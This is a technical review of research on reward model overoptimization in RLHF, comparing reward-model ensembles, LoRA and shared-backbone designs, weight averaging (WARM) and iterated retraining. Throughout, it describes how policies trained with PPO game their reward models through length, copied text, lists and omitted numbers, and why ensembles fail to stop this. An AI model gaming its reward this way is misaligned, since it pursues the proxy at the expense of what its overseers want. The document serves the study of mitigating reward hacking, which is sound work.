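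*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two model families, Llama and Gemma. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, Llama-based reward models tended to favor words such as "freedom", while Gemma-based ones tended to favor words such as "love". The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning were the same. If an ensemble were built on only one of these families, its members would all share that family's bias.

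The table gives best-of-n results for the largest reward models. The win rate is the share of prompts for which T5-XXL rated the selected response above one from the starting policy, so these win rates can't be compared with Coste and colleagues' win rates against single reward models.

| Reward model | Rule | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
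| Pretrain ensemble | mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble | minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Finetune ensemble | mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Finetune ensemble | mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Finetune ensemble | minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Single model | none | 85.3% | 77.9% |

On TL;DR, a finetune ensemble adds 2 points to the single model's win rate, and separate pretraining adds almost 3 more. The minimum, which is the WCO rule, does worse than the mean in every comparison in the table. Outside the table, it came out slightly ahead only with the smallest pretrain ensembles on TL;DR. With PaLM 2 as the judge, ensembles also beat single models on both tasks, but the types of ensemble did not differ significantly on Helpfulness.

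PPO moved the policy much further and exposed the limits of both types of ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues halved the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models on Helpfulness. The T5-XXL score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 with finetune ensembles, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with pretrain ensembles. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Separate pretraining thus prevented most of the damage. With larger reward models, the T5-XXL score showed no such decline for pretrain ensembles, but evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with T5-XXL. T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors.

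### The exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the policies' writing changed during PPO, using pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

On Helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent. In the preference data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the raters showed no obvious preference for them. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Raters had slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and PPO turned these preferences into large changes. On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

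Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the ensemble could not prevent these exploits because all its members rewarded them. The evidence is weaker for lists, because only three of the five members raised the share of lists to about 50 percent when used alone. Taking the minimum of the members' scores might therefore have resisted lists better than taking the mean did. The missing numbers are a different problem, because a summary without numbers is less likely to contradict the article, and the reward models may have been judging factual support correctly. The reward did not measure whether a summary was informative, so no ensemble trained for the same goal would fix this.

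To explain why ensemble members agree, Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. During optimization, a policy can move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A simple case shows how this defeats the conservative rules. Let x be the extra length of an answer, and suppose longer answers are better up to x = 1, after which extra length adds no benefit. The training data cover only values from 0 to 1, and five reward models learn to award 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per unit of length. The WCO score is 0.9x, which rises without limit. The UWO score with λ = 0.5 is x − 0.0025x², which rises until x = 200. Disagreement grows with x, but far too slowly to stop the policy near x = 1.

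### Why the verdict differs from Coste et al.'s

Eisenstein and colleagues describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues, who found that conservative rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n and, with a small KL penalty, in PPO. Ensemble diversity cannot explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, while even the more diverse pretrain ensembles failed in some of Eisenstein and colleagues' runs.

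The labels are a more likely reason. In Coste et al.'s experiment, the labels differed from the gold model's judgement only at random, whereas human comparisons contain systematic preferences that PPO can exaggerate, as it did with length and copying. This does not explain the lists, because the raters had not favoured them.

The length of training may matter too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty weight for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. Coste and colleagues mostly tracked KL divergence and gold score over 3,000-step runs. A policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence, so it may not have exploited the errors that the ensemble members share. Coste and colleagues' 10,000-step run stayed stable, but it used only one penalty weight.

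The choice of aggregation rule could explain part of the gap, because Eisenstein and colleagues illustrated the surviving exploits with the mean, which Coste and colleagues also found vulnerable. But penalizing disagreement did not reliably help in the PPO runs. In the Helpfulness runs with the smallest reward models and a penalty weight of 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the finetune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. The PPO results do not include the minimum, so they do not test WCO on human preferences.

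The minimum's weak performance in best-of-n is easier to reconcile with Coste and colleagues' results. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled at most 64 responses, which corresponds to about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, compared with 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' largest search. With so little optimization, there is less overrating to guard against, but the minimum still rejects good responses that a single member underrates. Neither study varied the labels, the training length and the rule one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

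## Cheaper ensembles, weight averaging and repeated retraining

Few developers can afford to pretrain five reward models, and even a finetune ensemble is expensive. An ensemble of k full reward models needs k times as much memory, and k times as much compute for training and scoring. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters took about four hours to train, compared with one hour for a single model, and 4.04 times as long to score a batch of responses. The burden is heaviest in PPO, which scores new responses throughout training and needs the reward models in memory alongside the policy.

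### Sharing most of the model

A reward model consists of a transformer, which turns the text into a long list of numbers, and an output layer, or head, which computes the score from them. Nearly all the parameters are in the transformer, so an ensemble whose members share it needs few more parameters than a single reward model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compare two ways of sharing the transformer.

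In the shared-backbone design, k heads take the output of one transformer as input. In the LoRA design, each member also has an adapter, a small set of trainable matrices that modifies the transformer for that member only. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million numbers. An adapter can modify it by adding the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many.

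If the transformer has M parameters, a head L and an adapter A, the costs are:

| Design | Parameters | Transformer passes per response |
|---|---|---|
| k full reward models | k(M + L) | k |
| Shared backbone | M + kL | 1 |
| LoRA ensemble | M + kL + kA | k |

LoRA saves memory but little scoring time, because each adapter changes the transformer's internal calculations and every member has to process the response separately.

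A less obvious weakness of the shared backbone is that averaging its heads' scores gives the score of a single reward model with one head. If f is the transformer's output for a response and wᵢ the weights of head i, that head's score is wᵢ · f, and the average score is the dot product of f with the average of the wᵢ. Under mean optimization, a shared-backbone ensemble can therefore differ from an ordinary reward model only through the way several heads shape the transformer during training. This does not apply to the minimum score, which no single linear head can reproduce.

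Zhang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models and averaged the rewards from the three members of each ensemble. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting responses with those of a GPT-3 baseline. Ensembles generally beat a single reward model. In best-of-n with up to 200 samples, the LoRA ensemble and the full ensemble did best. In PPO, the LoRA ensemble beat the shared backbone. It averaged 4.35 against 4.20 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, but each figure has an error of about 0.1, so the gap is suggestive at most. Zhang and colleagues also list 4.16 for the full ensemble, which is hard to interpret because they write that they could not run full ensembles in PPO. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean gave about the same results as the mean alone.

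The adapters did not work well on a transformer that had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained the whole transformer with several heads on simulated preferences, then trained the adapters and heads on human preferences. Every ensemble member inherits any mistake the transformer learns in the first stage.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, got better results from the shared backbone, perhaps because they took the minimum of the heads' scores. They ran PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of the same size and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. Three heads on one transformer largely prevented the fall and reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. The three-headed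 model needed one pass through the preference data, while the full models each needed three.

The result is based on three random seeds. The policy, proxies and gold model all come from the OPT family, so the gold model may miss errors that the proxies make. The heads also share the transformer's representation of each response, so if it represents a padded answer and a thorough one almost identically, the heads can hardly distinguish them.

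### Pushing the adapters apart

LoRA members can differ more than heads on a shared backbone, but they start out very similar. One of the two matrices in each adapter begins at zero, so no adapter changes the transformer at first, and training adds only small updates. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that disagreement within a plain LoRA ensemble measured uncertainty poorly, and suspected that the members were too alike. Their method, UP-RLHF, adds a term to the reward model's training loss that makes the adapters more diverse.

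The term acts on the matrix in each adapter that takes the transformer's internal signals as input. If these matrices are stacked on top of each other, the number of independent rows, called the rank, would measure diversity. When all members have the same matrix, the stack has no more independent rows than a single member, and when they differ completely, every row is independent. But rank is hard to optimize because it changes in jumps, so Zhai and colleagues use the nuclear norm instead. This is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions. They divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so that scaling up the entries doesn't increase the result.

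Suppose two members have one row each, of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, the Frobenius norm is √2, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the ratio rises to 2/√2, or 1.41. Training favours perpendicular rows, which guarantee that the adapters respond to different signals, but two members can still make the same mistake by computing the same wrong score from different signals.

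The policy is then trained on

mean − β₂ · (standard deviation − average standard deviation so far)

where β₂ sets the weight of the penalty. The last term keeps the penalty centred near zero. Unlike the variance in UWO, the standard deviation doubles when all scores double, so β₂ does not need retuning if the reward models use a larger scale. Zhai and colleagues keep a KL penalty as well, but argue that it is too weak where it matters most. For a bad response that the current policy gives less often than the starting policy did, the log-ratio in the KL penalty is negative, so the penalty becomes a bonus.

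They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and five-member ensembles built on a 350-million-parameter model. They also tested it on dialogue, using 7-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the ensembles. The adapters and heads made up 4.53 percent of the parameters in the smaller reward model and 1.25 percent in the larger one.

The small reward model's accuracy was 69.7 percent with or without the diversity term. The large one's rose from 71.0 to 72.0 percent with the term, compared with 68.5 percent for a single fully fine-tuned model. The term had a clearer effect during policy training. Disagreement in the plain ensemble rose sharply early on, between 0 and 50 nats of KL divergence, and then hardly distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones. In the diverse ensemble, disagreement grew gradually as the policy moved away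 from its starting point.

On summarization, a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean alone still overoptimized badly across four seeds, and subtracting the standard deviation stopped it. That is good evidence for the penalty, though the gold model had also relabelled the training comparisons, so the proxies had no systematic human errors to learn. On dialogue, where people provided the labels, UP-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF, which used a single fully fine-tuned reward model. That comparison changes the ensemble, the diversity term and the penalty together. The judge was a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained partly on the same human comparisons as the proxies, so they may share errors.

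### Which uncertainty estimate is best?

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating reward uncertainty under the same conditions. Two are ensembles, one of LoRA adapters and one of small neural network heads on a frozen transformer. The third randomly switches off parts of one model and measures how much its score varies. The fourth uses a single linear head and calculates how uncertain its weights are, given the training comparisons.

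Each method gives a range for every response's score. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses in a pair do not overlap, and the main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. All the methods were trained on the same three preference datasets, which have 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench.

The single linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three datasets. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. A frozen transformer gave much better results if it had already been trained to predict rewards. If the starting point was a general language model, it was better to adjust the whole network, as the LoRA and switching-off methods do. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the ETH researchers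 attribute to overconfidence.

These results come from fixed pairs of responses, without a policy being optimized against the reward models, so a method that does well on these pairs could still fail under PPO. Starting every member from the same trained reward model may make this failure more likely, because all the members would start with its errors.

### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merge several reward models into one by averaging their parameters. They fine-tune the models from the same pretrained model, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and sometimes starting from different checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning. Training takes as much compute as it does for a full ensemble, but the merged model needs no more memory or scoring time than a single reward model.

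Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless network. Swapping two internal units, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order. Averaging them would then mix unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model keep their units aligned. Ramé and colleagues checked that their reward models have a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that mixing two models' weights in any proportion gives accuracy at least as high as averaging their accuracies in the same proportion. The property does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random starting point.

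When the models are close together, the merged model also scores much like an ensemble. Let φ₁ to φₖ be the models' parameters and φ̄ their average. To a first approximation,

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · (φᵢ − φ̄)

where ∇r is the rate at which the score changes with each parameter. The deviations φᵢ − φ̄ add up to zero, so the average of the scores r(φᵢ) is approximately r(φ̄). WARM is therefore a cheap version of mean optimization, with no built-in pessimism.

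The approximation leaves out a difference that matters when labels are noisy. Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature of the text with probability p. An ensemble of many models gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the parameters scales the feature down by p twice, once where the network detects it and once where the head uses it, so its weight is proportional to p². A quirk that only a fifth of the runs learn gets a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the merged model.

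To test this, they flipped 25 percent of the training labels and compared merging two reward models with averaging their scores. The merged model reproduced fewer of the flipped labels, so it had memorized less of the noise. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, but more accurate, by at most about one percentage point, on summaries from policies that had not supplied any training data.

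A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. Weight averaging thus removes errors specific to individual runs, which an ensemble also reduces, but keeps errors that all runs share. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on length, WARM will probably do the same.

In reinforcement learning on the Reddit summarization task, a policy trained with six merged reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons. The judge was PaLM-L, the large language model that had also labelled the training comparisons. The result therefore shows that WARM captured PaLM-L's preferences better, but it can't reveal where those differ from human preferences. The WARM policy, the best of all those tested, had trained for 3,500 steps and the other for 3,000. Merging two models also beat averaging the scores of two,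 but Ramé and colleagues did not run larger ensembles because of the computation required. WARM delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. Merging ten models instead of six delayed it further without raising the peak.

Unlike an ensemble, WARM produces a single merged model, so there is no disagreement between members to measure and neither WCO nor UWO is possible. The members must also share a pretrained model, so WARM cannot use separately pretrained ones, which gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best protection in PPO.

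According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google used an improved version of WARM in reinforcement learning for Gemma 3, a family of open models. The weight-averaged reward models were trained on human feedback. Other rewards came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems, so the quality of Gemma 3 is not evidence for WARM in particular.

Fu and Xue's own method, UMM-RM, also produces a single merged model but needs only one training run. They make eight copies of certain layers inside one reward model, train the copies to specialize, and merge them by weighted averaging. This takes about twice as long as training an ordinary reward model. In PPO with human preference labels, the better versions of UMM-RM generally reached higher gold scores than three-member WARM or four-member ensembles.

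Their comparisons also bear on Coste and colleagues' rules. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the responses of policies trained with UMM-RM and with each type of ensemble:

| Ensemble rule | UMM-RM wins | Ties | Ensemble wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| UWO | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| WCO | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The mean did best and WCO worst, and the order was the same against a weaker version of UMM-RM. Coste and colleagues instead found that both conservative rules beat the mean in PPO. Fu and Xue used the same KL penalty weight of 0.01 but human labels instead of randomly flipped ones, which fits the suspicion that the conservative rules' advantage depends on the kind of label error. The evidence is indirect because Fu and Xue did not compare the ensembles directly with each other.

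### Retraining the reward model

Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed, but developers often collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and Coste and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared its answers, and PPO ran for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty of 0.0001.

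After the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, whichever way Wolf and colleagues combined the comparisons. Gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. It beat using only the latest comparisons and also beat sampling from all rounds while keeping the dataset the same size. The amount of data may have mattered so much because each round added only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to clearly beat chance.

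Restarting the policy from its supervised fine-tuned version in every round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even though the reward model had improved.

They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With 70 million parameters per reward model, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone, and averaging the weights did about as well as averaging the scores. With 160 million parameters, the mean and WCO both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of pooling the data.

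This does not directly test Coste et al.'s ensembles, whose members learned from the same comparisons with different seeds. Here, each member was trained on responses from a different stage of the policy's training. Averaging over rounds weights the older reward models as heavily as the newest, although they were never trained on responses like those the current policy produces. Splitting the comparisons by round also leaves each member with less data than one pooled reward model would have. A direct test would train several reward models with different seeds on the pooled comparisons in every round.
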